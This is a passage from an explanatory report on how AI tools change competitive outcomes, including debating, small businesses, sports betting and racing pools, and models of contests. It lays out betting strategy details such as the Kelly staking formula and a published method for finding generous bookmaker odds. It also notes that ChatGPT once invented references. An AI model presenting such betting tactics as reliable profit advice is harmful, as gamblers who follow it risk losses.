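| Bottom half in the first round | 30.7 | 30.1 | −0.6 |

The largest gain went to students with scholarships for academic excellence, but only 21 students had one, and only about nine of those used ChatGPT. One or two unusually good speakers could have produced much of the difference. The split by first-round score uses many more students and shows a smaller effect in the same direction, but that effect is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ChatGPT helped weaker debaters little than that it helped strong ones a lot.

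Before they had ChatGPT, the scholarship students debated no better than everybody else, with both groups averaging 29.4 points in the first round. ChatGPT therefore opened a new gap in debating skill rather than widening an existing one. Among students who used it, those with a scholarship scored an estimated advantage of about 2.8 points over those without.

Roldán-Monés attributes the result to what debaters have to do with ChatGPT's answers. A support agent can send a suggested reply unchanged, but a debater has to pick out the useful arguments, present them aloud and respond to an unpredictable rival. The judges' ratings fit this account. With ChatGPT, scholarship students improved on credible evidence, rhetoric, refuting the rival and the strength of their arguments, by 1.4 to 1.9 points out of 10 on each. The other students improved only in clarity, by about 0.2 points. ChatGPT could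 give them a structure for a speech, but at the time it also invented references, which they may not have noticed.

Comfort in the language of the debate is another possible explanation. Among scholarship students, 95% said they felt comfortable in it, compared with 52% of the others. The competition took place partly in English, and a student who struggles to speak freely can't make much use of a longer list of arguments. Roldán-Monés adjusted the scores for comfort in the language, but ChatGPT may still have helped students more if they were comfortable in it.

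The results also show that performing better doesn't always mean winning more often. Students with ChatGPT scored 0.6 points higher when their rival didn't have it and 0.7 points higher when the rival did. They won about 10 percentage points more often against rivals without ChatGPT, but this advantage disappeared against rivals with it. Each of these estimates is too uncertain to rely on individually, but the rules explain why the advantage would disappear. Only one speaker can win, so when both use ChatGPT, users win about half of the debates however much their speeches improve.

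Roldán-Monés gave €100 in vouchers to each of the five best students with ChatGPT and the five best without, so access to the tool could not change the total that either group received. Within the ChatGPT group, any extra benefit to strong students would have made it harder for weaker ones to win a prize.

The students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A modern chatbot could probably write a better opening speech, and students were allowed to read from a screen. They had to answer their rivals themselves, but if the rules allowed live assistance, a chatbot could listen to the rival and draft the refutation. Debating would then be more like help-desk work, and weaker speakers might gain most.

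### Small firms in Kenya

A small business owner faces an even more open-ended problem than a debater, because no one gives the owner a question to answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from fast-food shops to poultry farms. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Average profits were about 19,500 shillings (roughly $120) a month.

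The researchers randomly chose 322 of the entrepreneurs to receive a business assistant built on GPT-4, which they could use through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the user could type a number to get more detail on one of them. Its instructions steered it towards advice that suited small Kenyan firms, such as borrowing from relatives or joining an informal savings group instead of looking for venture capital. The other 318 received guides to running a small business, which almost nobody used.

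To measure the effect, Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single index, which they built from surveys before and after the assistant became available. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But firms that had started below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better, according to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later published version. (The 2024 working paper put the weaker firms' loss at about 8%.)

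The loss among weaker firms is a more reliable finding than the gain among stronger firms. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Both findings rely on entrepreneurs' own reports of their sales and profits.

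Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked about similar topics, received similar advice and were about equally likely to change something in their businesses, but they followed different suggestions. The average user received nearly two dozen suggestions, and weaker entrepreneurs more often chose generic ones, such as advertising or cutting prices. Stronger entrepreneurs found changes that suited their own businesses. One found another source of power during blackouts, and another introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

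Ordinary advice, such as cutting prices, can harm a shop. Suppose a shop buys an item for 8, sells it for 10 and sells 100 a month, for a profit of 200. If it cuts its price by 10%, it earns only 1 on each item and has to sell 200 to make the same profit. Few shops will double their sales that way, but one with many potential customers nearby might, so the same advice can be good for one owner and bad for another.

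Otis and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the main result, and part of the evidence is crude. They identified owners who had cut prices or advertised by searching the owners' descriptions for words such as "discount", "free" and "offer". But the explanation accounts well for the contrast with customer support. A novice there can usually send the suggested reply and do better than before, whereas an entrepreneur with twenty suggestions of mixed quality can do worse by choosing badly.

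The stronger firms in the trial probably didn't gain by taking customers from the weaker ones, because the participants came from all over a country of more than 50 million people. The weaker firms would therefore have done worse even if no participants had competed with each other. Likewise, the debaters' scores rose or failed to rise before anyone compared them with a rival's. In both experiments, a chatbot failed to help weaker people catch up mainly because of the task, not the competition.

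One participant in the trial sold motorcycle parts and asked how to win back customers who had gone to competitors. Another wanted to supply T-shirts to a school that already had other suppliers. If the assistant helped them, some of their new sales would have come from firms outside the trial, which the researchers never surveyed.

A competitor may also respond to a price cut. If the shop in the example cuts its price to 9 and a similar shop next door follows the same advice, neither attracts the other's customers. Both still sell 100 items a month, but each makes a profit of 100 instead of 200. Their customers keep the difference, so competition between small firms is not zero-sum once one counts the people who buy from them.

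## Sports betting and racing pools

In betting, whatever one person wins comes from a bookmaker or from other bettors. The odds already contain a forecast of the result, so prediction software makes a bettor money only if its forecasts are more accurate than those in the odds.

### Bookmakers and pools

A bookmaker sets a price for each outcome and takes the other side of every bet. In the United States, a customer usually stakes 110 to win 100 on either side of an evenly balanced bet. If two customers back opposite sides, the bookmaker collects 220, returns 210 to the winner and keeps 10, about 4.5% of the stakes. If most of the money is on the winning side, the bookmaker loses, so it has reason to care how skilled its customers are.

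The operator of a racing pool collects all the stakes on a race, deducts a cut called the takeout, and shares the rest among the people who backed the winner, without setting odds. Suppose bettors stake 100,000 on a race, 40,000 of it on one horse, and the takeout is 20%. If that horse wins, its backers share the remaining 80,000 and get back 2 for every 1 they staked. The operator keeps 20,000 whichever horse wins, so a skilled bettor's winnings come from the other bettors.

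### The 52.4% threshold

A bettor who risks 110 to win 100 and wins a share p of their bets makes an average of 100 × p − 110 × (1 − p) per bet. They break even when p is 110/210, or about 52.4%. If an AI tool raised a novice from 48% to 51% and an expert from 53% to 55%, the novice would still lose money on average, and the expert would make more per bet than before.

| Bettor | Wins without the tool | Profit per 110 staked | Wins with the tool | Profit per 110 staked |
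|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 48% | −9.2 | 51% | −2.9 |
| Expert | 53% | +1.3 | 55% | +5.5 |

The accuracy gap narrows from 5 percentage points to 4. If both keep betting 110, the payoff gap also narrows, from 10.5 to 8.4. But the novice still loses money, and the expert's profit roughly quadruples.

The expert can also stake more. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe a rule that John Kelly published in 1956 for making a bettor's capital grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a winning bet earns r per unit staked, the bettor should stake this fraction of their capital:

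(r × p − (1 − p)) / r

At these odds r is 100/110, so the formula gives 1.3% for a bettor who wins 53% of the time and 5.5% for one who wins 55%. With capital of 10,000, the expert's stake rises from 130 to 550 and the expected profit per bet from about 1.5 to 27.5. For the novice the formula gives a negative number even with the tool, so the best stake is zero. If the novice keeps staking 110, the difference between the two bettors' average results grows from about 11 per bet to about 30, even though the tool has narrowed the gap in their accuracy.

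The novice may not notice the losses for a long time. Someone who wins 51% of bets has about a 38% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and about a 20% chance after 1,000. A lucky start may look like proof that the tool works and tempt the novice to bet more often.

### Chatbots at the World Cup

The 2026 World Cup was a good test of language models as bettors, since no model could have seen the results of its 104 matches in training. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four chatbots through their consumer interfaces, with web search. About a day before each match, each chatbot estimated the chances of a win, draw or loss and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money. The researchers settled the bets at real pre-match odds.

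| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on the favorite in every match | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

Three chatbots made a profit, but a person with no tool could have done about as well by backing the favorite every time. Favorites won more often than their odds implied, so part of everyone's profit was luck and might not recur in another tournament.

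The chatbots picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. They differed mainly in how much they staked and how often they bet against the favorite. Claude mentioned the betting odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets were against the market favorite, and it lost 24% of what it staked on those bets. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok made money on them but placed only five.

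The chatbots' forecasts were no better than the bookmakers'. Ding and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The bookmakers' odds scored 0.469 and the best chatbot scored 0.471. Giving each of the three possible results a one-third chance would score 0.667.

Other tests of models on the same tournament had similar results. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models with web search to predict each match. On average, they picked the right result 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favorite. They did best on lopsided matches, where a winning bet on the favorite pays least. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by seven models with and without web search. Search made little difference,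 improving the Brier score by only 0.023.

The most favorable finding comes from *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a nearly identical name. Its best system predicted match results slightly more accurately than the betting market and human fans.

Wang, Bian and colleagues also asked about handicap bets, which give the weaker team a head start in goals and are closer to the 110-to-100 bets above. Claude was right 58.7% of the time, well above the 52.4% needed to break even at those odds. But a bettor who only breaks even in the long run would do at least this well over 104 matches about one time in eight, and Claude was the best of six models, so the result could easily be luck.

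### A season of betting by program

Grady and colleagues tested five models on the full work of betting, which includes deciding how much to stake as well as predicting winners. Each model started with the same capital and replayed the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. It had decades of past results, player statistics and odds, and had to build its own forecasting program and choose its bets. The researchers ran each model through the season five times.

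Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% of its capital for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. That season's results were probably in the models' training data, which should have helped them, although they were instructed to bet by rules and not from memory.

Two people took the same test, with a week to prepare. One had built football models for two years and made 5.1%. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The experienced bettor designed about 260 statistical measures, kept fewer than ten and placed only 39 bets all season. That bettor estimated a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season proves little. The bookmaker's margin was 5.3%, more than a professional would willingly pay.

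An experienced bettor would probably catch many of the models' mistakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for Kelly's formula but never used it, and one of its runs ended with a bet of 98% of its remaining capital on a single match. In most runs, the models had no general way to handle newly promoted teams, which have little recent history in the league.

Grady and colleagues asked professionals to write a checklist for judging betting strategies. When they gave it to Claude Opus 4.6 before the season, the model's average loss shrank from 11.2% to 0.7%. This suggests that the model complements betting skill, since a novice wouldn't know what to put on such a list. But the researchers ran this version only three times, and the model's original runs ranged from −45% to +21%, so the improvement may be partly luck.

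More capable models have come out since and may do better, but bookmakers and professional bettors can use them too, which would make the odds harder to beat.

Running a model like GPT-5.4 for a season cost about $2,000, so a bettor who matched the experienced person's 5% return would need about $40,000 in capital to cover it.

### Real money and copied bets

Models have also traded with real money on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each for 57 days. The models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on one market, Kalshi, and an average of 1.1% over a shorter period on another, Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available contracts. Models that did more research did no better. The contracts covered politics, weather and finance as well as sports, so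 the losses don't measure sports betting alone.

Sellers of betting tips and apps have an incentive to publicize their winning weeks, so independent evidence would be valuable. There seems to be no published trial in which researchers gave a betting tool to some bettors but not others and compared how much money they won or lost. Among tools that give advice, the chatbots at the World Cup come closest to such a trial.

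Another kind of tool copies people who have been winning. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes a program that looked for skilled traders on a prediction market and repeated their trades. It gained about $44 in simulated trading between 13 and 24 October 2026, but lost about $3 trading with real money from 19 October. The sums are tiny and the periods differ, so these results aren't enough to estimate what copying would earn in the long run. But a copier always trades after the original trader, often at a worse price, and simulations can easily understate that cost.

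### Beating bookmakers with their own odds

A simple rule has done better than most of these models. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) assumed that the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers were about right and looked for a single bookmaker whose odds were unusually generous, rather than forecasting football matches themselves.

The researchers wrote odds as the total amount returned per 1 staked. If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the implied chance is 1/2.00, or 50%. They subtracted 5 percentage points, mostly to allow for the bookmakers' margin, which leaves 45%. A bet with a 45% chance of winning breaks even at odds of 1/0.45, or about 2.22. The rule was to bet if any bookmaker offered more than that.

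On ten years of past matches, the rule would have returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the 5-point allowance by checking which values worked well on past data. They then spent six months recording new odds between one and five hours before kickoff, and the rule returned 9.9% over 6,994 simulated bets.

Finally, they bet real money for five months, planning to stake $50 each time, and made $957.50 on 265 bets. They report a return of 8.5%, although that profit would be a 7.2% return if every stake was $50. Combining these bets with an earlier practice run, they calculated that random betting would have done as well about one time in eleven. The real bets are therefore weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the much larger simulations.

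In the six months of new odds, a simulated bettor who chose matches and outcomes at random, but always took the best odds on offer, made 0.2% on average. A bettor who picks at random and always pays 110 to win 100 loses 4.5%. Comparing prices therefore seems to recover nearly all of the bookmaker's margin without any forecasting skill. A program can compare prices as well for a novice as for an expert, which makes it a better substitute for skill than a chatbot's tips. In practice the gain would be smaller, because about 30% of the odds that the researchers' program displayed had changed by the time they went to place the bet.

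A few months after the real betting began, some bookmakers started holding bets for manual inspection, and most limited the researchers to less than their usual $50 stake. The researchers gave up after these restrictions, which included a maximum bet of $1.25 at one bookmaker.

### How bookmakers limit winners

A bookmaker can identify a skilled customer before that customer is ahead by checking whether they regularly get better odds than the closing line, the final odds before an event starts. The closing line reflects late news such as injuries and is usually the most accurate price. Someone who bets on a team at odds of 2.10 has beaten the closing line if the odds fall to 1.95 by kickoff. A bettor who wins 55% of the time has about a 31% chance of being behind after 100 bets, but a record of beating the closing line can reveal their skill much sooner.

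The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes data on how the state's bookmakers limit customers' bets. Each bookmaker gives a customer a "stake factor", which raises or lowers the largest bet they can place. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, while those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status.

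In December 2024, operators had reduced the limits on only 0.64% of accounts. But about 70% of those accounts could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum, and one in eight could bet less than 1% of it. Most stake factors did not change over the next six months, even when the customer's record against the closing line changed substantially.

The commission also asked operators whether they used AI to set limits, but it promised to keep their answers confidential. Kaunitz and colleagues write that bookmakers use teams of data scientists to forecast results. Public evidence doesn't show how much bookmakers use AI to judge customers, though simply comparing the odds a customer took with the closing line would identify many good bettors without it.

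In the earlier example, the expert with the tool staked 550 and expected to make 27.5 per bet. If the bookmaker allows only a tenth of that stake, the expert makes 2.75. The novice still loses 2.9, so the difference between their results falls from about 30 per bet to less than 6. The bookmaker keeps the money the expert would have made, and the novice is no better off. If a much better tool raised the novice's win rate to 55%, the bookmaker would have the same reason to limit the novice.

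Restrictions seem more common in Britain. The Gambling Commission, the country's regulator, collected data on about 15 million active accounts with large online operators. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, operators had restricted 643,779 accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. They had reduced the maximum stake on 2.68% of all accounts and closed 2.23%, often after reducing the stake.

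These figures count accounts, and many people have several, as the regulator warned in a text reproduced by SoloAzar. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* surveyed almost 10,000 bettors, of whom 31.9% reported a restriction on at least one account in the past year. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more, and more skillfully, than most customers. Together, the two figures suggest that operators restrict few accounts overall but often restrict serious bettors.

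Bookmakers defend the limits as a way to stay in business. Cory Fox of FanDuel, one of the largest American operators, told the Massachusetts commission that limits help "manage our liability exposure and avoid unsustainable losses", the Daily Hampshire Gazette reports. He mentioned customers who exploit pricing errors or bet on a game while watching it in the stadium.

Results from Prime, a New Jersey bookmaker that accepts everybody on the same terms, give this argument some support. InGame reports that Prime kept 1.78% of stakes in 2023 and lost 1.16% in 2024. It would have kept about 4.5% if customers had staked equal amounts on both sides, risking 110 to win 100. Skilled customers probably took much of the difference, though luck also affects a single bookmaker's results. A bookmaker that can't turn such customers away may have to offer everyone worse odds, much as a market maker widens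 the spread to cover losses to faster traders.

In December 2025 the Massachusetts commission voted to draft rules that would require operators to notify customers whose bets they limit, and to say why and in which markets. This would help people with good tools understand what had happened but would not let them bet more. Dorson (2025) reports in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* that a consultant advised the state to go further and allow exchanges and prediction markets, where customers bet against one another. An exchange operator earns a fee from both sides, so it has no reason to limit winners. But the winners' money then comes from other customers, as it does in a racing pool.

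### Benter's method

The best-known success with a computer model was in Hong Kong's racing pools, where Bill Benter built a program that estimated each horse's chances. He explained the method in a report from the 1990s, reprinted as Benter (2008), *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*. FlowingData (2018), quoting a Bloomberg feature, puts the winnings at almost $1 billion.

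The important step was to combine the program's estimates with the public's. Suppose a horse has attracted 20% of the stakes and the takeout is 20%. The pool then pays 4 for every 1 staked, so a bet breaks even if the horse has a 25% chance. If the program's estimate is 30%, the expected profit is 20%. But the public may have information that the program lacks, such as that the horse looks unwell. If the program and the public have been equally reliable in the past, a reasonable estimate is 25%, halfway between the public's 20% and the program's 30%, and the expected profit disappears. Benter combined the estimates with a statistical formula instead of a simple average. The bettors he profited from were therefore also improving his estimates.

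He also staked less than Kelly's formula recommends, because an overestimated advantage leads to bets that are too large. The pool limited his bets further, because betting on a horse lowers its payout. In the first pool example, a bet of 10,000 on the horse that pays 2 raises the total to 110,000 and the money on that horse to 50,000, so the horse pays 1.76 after the takeout. If it has a 60% chance of winning, the bettor still makes 5.6% on average. A bet of 20,000 would lower the payout to 1.60, and the bettor would lose 4% on average.

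Benter's program took a great deal of skill and work to build. It used only about 20 inputs, but finding them took years. He once traveled from Hong Kong to an English archive to copy old weather records, entered them into his computers and found that the weather had no effect on race results. His case may also be unrepresentative, because he won, and people whose programs lost money had less reason to publish their methods.

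The Hong Kong Jockey Club, which runs the pools, later put detailed racing data and analysis on its website. It also color-coded its odds boards to show sudden large bets, so that ordinary bettors could see which horses the computer teams were backing.

### Computer teams in American pools

Computer-assisted betting now accounts for about 25% to 35% of the money in American racing pools, according to Daily Racing Form (2025). The programs compare their own estimates with the current state of the pool and bet as late as possible, because they can't calculate how their bets will change the payout until then.

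Late bets hurt people who have already placed theirs. In the pool example, suppose a novice with a good forecasting tool correctly gives the horse a 55% chance. At a payment of 2, a bet on it returns 10% on average, so the novice bets. In the last seconds, a computer team adds 10,000 on the same horse. The payment falls to 1.76, and the novice's bet now loses about 3% on average.

Computer teams also pay less to bet. According to TrueNicks, they typically receive large rebates because they bet so much. A team that loses 5% on its bets before the rebate but gets back 10% of its stakes makes a 5% profit, while a casual bettor who placed the same bets without a rebate would lose 5%.

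How much the other bettors lose depends on how much the teams bet. Suppose the teams break even before rebates in a pool with a takeout of 20%. If they stake 20 of every 100, they get 20 back. The other bettors stake 80 and share the remaining 60, so they lose 25% instead of 20%. If the teams stake 30 of every 100, the others lose about 29%.

The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the Aqueduct, Belmont and Saratoga tracks, has gone furthest in limiting the teams. In 2021 it restricted their bets on the winning horse during the last two minutes before a race. From 5 February 2026 it limited them to six bets per second during the last minute in nearly all its other pools. Daily Racing Form's *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions* (2026) describes the six-bet limit as roughly the pace a sophisticated bettor can manage with generally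 available tools.

Prices became steadier. NYRA's measure of how much payouts jump in its exacta pools, where bettors have to name the first two horses in order, fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 after mid-February, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). The teams' share of NYRA's stakes fell from just over 20% to 12% or 13%, Saratoga Living reports. Under the same assumptions as before, other bettors would lose about 23% instead of 25% if the teams' share were 12%. This estimate is rough because NYRA's published figures show how much people bet, not what they won or lost.

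Total betting rose at the Belmont Stakes festival in June 2026, although tracks had feared it would collapse without the teams. The teams bet $22.1 million, down from $40.0 million a year earlier, while other bettors raised their stakes by 12.7% to $177.8 million. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) reports that Saratoga's summer season then set a betting record of $905.4 million. But during Aqueduct's winter season, total stakes fell by 24%, partly because of bad weather and canceled races, according to Parameter. Better race cards or growing interest could also explain the summer gains. "Other bettors" means everyone NYRA doesn't count as a computer team, so a team that changed how it bets might have moved from one group to the other.

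David O'Rourke, NYRA's chief executive, accepts that the limits have "an economic cost" but says the old conditions were driving ordinary customers away. Larger bets by those customers benefit the track and help pay for prizes, but it is less clear whether the bettors themselves benefit. Someone who used to lose 25% of $1,000 and now loses 23% of $1,127 is worse off by about $9.

NYRA has also said it will open its live betting data to any player, according to Daily Racing Form. This will remove one of the teams' advantages, but the feed changes every second, so it is useful mainly to people who have a program to read it, and most racegoers don't have one.

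## When rivals can all buy the same tool

Most AI tools for chess, poker or investing are cheap enough for every competitor to buy. A few simple models help explain why such a tool shrinks the gap between competitors in some contests and widens it in others.

### Three patterns of gain

Suppose two rivals have skills of 40 and 60 on a scale that ends at 100. A tool that adds 20 to each leaves the gap at 20. A tool that moves each rival halfway to 100 is a substitute for skill. It narrows the gap to 10, because the weaker rival has further to go. A tool that multiplies each rival's skill by 1.5 is a complement to skill, and it widens the gap to 30.

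| What the tool does | Weaker rival | Stronger rival | Gap | Weaker rival's share of total skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40% |
| Adds 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 43% |
| Closes half the distance to 100 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 47% |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 40% |

The last column matters in a contest that works like a raffle, with one ticket for each point of skill. The multiplying tool widens the gap by 10 points there but changes nobody's chances. In a contest that works like the Elo formula, where only the difference in skill counts, the same tool would lower the weaker rival's chances.

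A tool's effect can shift from one pattern to another as the tool improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models people who need two skills, one of which a tool can take over. They use the tool only if it is better than they are at that skill.

Suppose performance is the square root of the product of preparation and improvisation. The weaker player has 16 for preparation and 36 for improvisation, for a performance of 24. The stronger has 64 and 81, for a performance of 72. A tool that prepares at a level of 64 doubles the weaker player's performance to 48 and does nothing for the stronger player, so the gap falls from 48 to 24. A tool that prepares at 256 raises their performances to 96 and 144, which brings the gap back to 48. Any further improvement in the tool widens the gap beyond its original size, because the stronger player still improvises better.

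At first, the stronger player performed three times as well as the weaker one, but only 1.5 times as well with either tool. In the raffle contest, the weaker player's chance of winning would rise from 25% to 40% and stay there. Agrawal and colleagues likewise point out that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises.

Rivals may also be good at different things. Suppose the stronger player scores 64 in preparation and 16 in improvisation, for an overall performance of 32, while the weaker player scores 16 and 36, for a performance of 24. If both use a tool that prepares at 64, the weaker player rises to 48 and the stronger stays at 32. If the tool instead improvises at 36, the stronger player rises to 48 and the weaker stays at 24.

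People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, among 1,618 working Americans, and a positive correlation in every industry and occupation they examined. But they also show that sorting can reverse this. If a firm hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better than their colleagues at one task must be worse at another. Chess websites that pair players of similar rating sort people in much the same way. Among players rated 1,500, a tool for openings would mostly help those whose endgames are better than their openings. The players' ranking could change a great deal even if the average gap between them stayed the same.

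As Benzell and Myers acknowledge, the assumption that people use a tool only when it beats their own skill is doubtful. For example, weaker Kenyan business owners did worse with a chatbot than without one.

### Why both rivals buy

Suppose two equally strong rivals compete for a prize of 100. The tool costs 10, and a player who has it wins 70% of the time against a rival who doesn't. The table shows a player's expected winnings minus any money spent on the tool.

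| | Rival doesn't buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player doesn't buy** | 50 | 30 |
| **Player buys** | 60 | 40 |

Each rival is 10 better off buying the tool, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each still wins half the time, but their expected payoff falls from 50 to 40. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The tool adds 20 to a player's expected winnings in either column, so each player would pay any price below 20. At a price of 19 both would buy, and the seller would collect 38 of the 100, much as a poker site takes a share of the pot.

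The players can't solve the problem by promising each other not to buy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point about firms that automate work. In its simplest version, a firm saves money by automating a task, but this reduces demand, and all the firms share that loss equally. Suppose there are five firms, the saving is 6 and the lost demand is 10. A firm that automates gains 6 and bears only 2 of the loss it causes, so it comes out 4 ahead. If all five automate, each saves 6 but loses 10. Even if every firm knows this and agrees to hold back, each would still earn more by breaking the agreement, so only a binding one would work.

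Trading firms that keep paying for faster connections are in the same position. A ban on the tool would save each of the equal rivals 10 if somebody could enforce it, but nobody can enforce one in correspondence chess.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies the same reasoning to research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programs. When an assistant uses AI, the professor gets more visible work from them, which makes every other applicant look worse. Once all applicants use AI, they have to produce more to keep their rank.

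More people may also enter a contest when taking part becomes easier. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, notes that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose 60.4% in a year. If the number of grants stayed fixed, that increase would cut a 15% success rate to about 9%. AI help with writing proposals may be one reason for the increase, but the number of applications alone doesn't show that.

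### Unequal rivals

The dilemma depends on the rivals being equal. Suppose the players rated 1800 and 1500 now compete for a sponsor's prize of 100. Without a tool, their expected winnings are 85 and 15. A tool that costs 10 would add 200 rating points to the weaker player and 50 to the stronger. The weaker player buys it because it adds at least 18 to their expected winnings. The stronger player doesn't because it would add at most 6.

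| Tool | Price | Who buys | Stronger player keeps | Weaker player keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85 | 15 |
| Substitute (+200 weaker, +50 stronger) | 10 | Weaker only | 64 | 26 |
| Complement (+50 weaker, +100 stronger) | 5 | Stronger only | 86 | 9 |

With the substitute, the weaker player is better off than before and would oppose a ban. A lower price wouldn't necessarily help this player, because at a price of 5 the stronger player would buy too, and the weaker would keep about 25 instead of 26.

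With the complement, the stronger player gains only 1 after paying for the tool, the weaker player loses 6, and the seller gets the difference. At a price of 10, neither player would buy it.

These calculations assume that both players know exactly what the tool would add. Real competitors have to guess, and on Lichess weaker players were less willing than stronger ones to study their losses, even though the analysis was free.

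### When outsiders benefit

A contest that costs the contestants money can still be worthwhile if somebody else benefits. Suppose the two equal rivals are firms bidding for a contract worth 100, and the tool makes the winner's work worth 30 more to the client. Each firm buys it for 10 and so expects 40 instead of 50. Together they lose 20, but the client gains 30.

If the client now pays 125 for the better work, each firm expects 62.5, or 52.5 after buying the tool. Both firms and the client are then better off than before. At a contract price of 120, the firms would be exactly as well off as before. In a poker game or a futures market, the extra 20 would have to come from an organizer or sponsor. Spectators may enjoy better chess, but they have no reason to pay more for better last-round bets in online poker.

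### A contest model with AI

The adoption examples take the tool's effect as given, but in the model in *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), that effect depends on how contestants spend their effort. The model explains why stronger players may keep their lead while AI is weak and lose it once AI is strong.

Contestants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. They divide their effort between creative work, such as devising a new approach, and mechanistic work, such as trying one standard setting after another. Both kinds of work are equally demanding. Abler contestants achieve more with creative work, while mechanistic work is equally productive for everyone and becomes more productive as AI improves. Performance is the combined output of the two, plus some luck, and the best performances win the prizes.

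A simplified version has thresholds like the model's. Suppose an hour of creative work adds 2 points for a weak contestant and 6 for a strong one.

- **Mechanistic work adds 1 point an hour.** Both contestants work creatively, and the strong one gains 4 more points an hour.
- **AI raises this to 4.** The weak contestant switches to mechanistic work and the strong one doesn't. The lead falls to 2 points an hour.
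- **AI raises it to 8.** Both switch and perform equally well, so luck decides who wins.

In the full model, each extra hour adds less than the one before, so contestants often mix the two kinds of work. Below a lower threshold of AI capability, more able contestants always perform better on average. Above an upper threshold, nobody does any creative work and ability makes no difference. Between the two thresholds, the weaker contestants all perform alike, while the stronger ones still do better. Correspondence chess seems close to the upper threshold, except that its games end in draws rather than wins decided by luck.

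Competition also changes how people work. The least able contestants do more mechanistic work than they would without a prize, but no more creative work. More able contestants do more of both. Even the most able, who would do no mechanistic work without a prize, may have to do some to keep their rank.

Qiu and colleagues recommend giving more of the prize money to the top finishers. In their model, this raises everyone's performance and leaves fewer people doing only mechanistic work. But in Valvassori Bolgè's model of contests without AI, a lottery among everybody above a threshold produces the most total effort if performance closely reflects effort, because it attracts people who would otherwise stay out. Rewarding the best performers works better when performance is a poor guide to effort. His contestants are equally able and have only one kind of effort, so the two models don't strictly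 conflict. AI probably makes performance a poorer guide to effort, which would favor rewarding the best performers in both models.

Qiu and colleagues tested their model on 28 contests between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. Experts scored about 3.6 points out of 100 higher than other contestants. Among nearly 1,500 entries with public code, experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques per entry than others did (the average was 0.9) and about as many mechanistic ones.

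These measures are rough. A language model sorted the techniques, and a stronger model confirmed only 63% of its "creative" labels, though the researchers then used the stronger model's labels. Kaggle bases expert status on how much other users like a person's shared code, and only about 3% of entries had public code.

All the contests also took place before ChatGPT, so they test only the part of the model in which AI is weak. Nobody has yet shown that real contests have an upper threshold. The model's assumption that AI adds nothing to creative work already looks doubtful. If AI can replace the ideas of the most able contestants, their lead should disappear sooner than the model predicts, but if it helps them develop better ideas, their lead could grow.

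### What the tool does to later skill

Qiu and colleagues keep ability fixed, though they note that AI could raise or lower it over time. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that people gain skill from the work they do themselves and lose it on the work they hand to AI. Skill then settles at

long-run skill = potential × (1 − share of work handed to AI)

Someone who hands half their work to AI ends up at half their potential skill. If AI complements skill, skilled people use it more and lose practice, which makes it less useful to them, so they use it less and regain skill. As a result, people with the same potential all end up at the same skill level.

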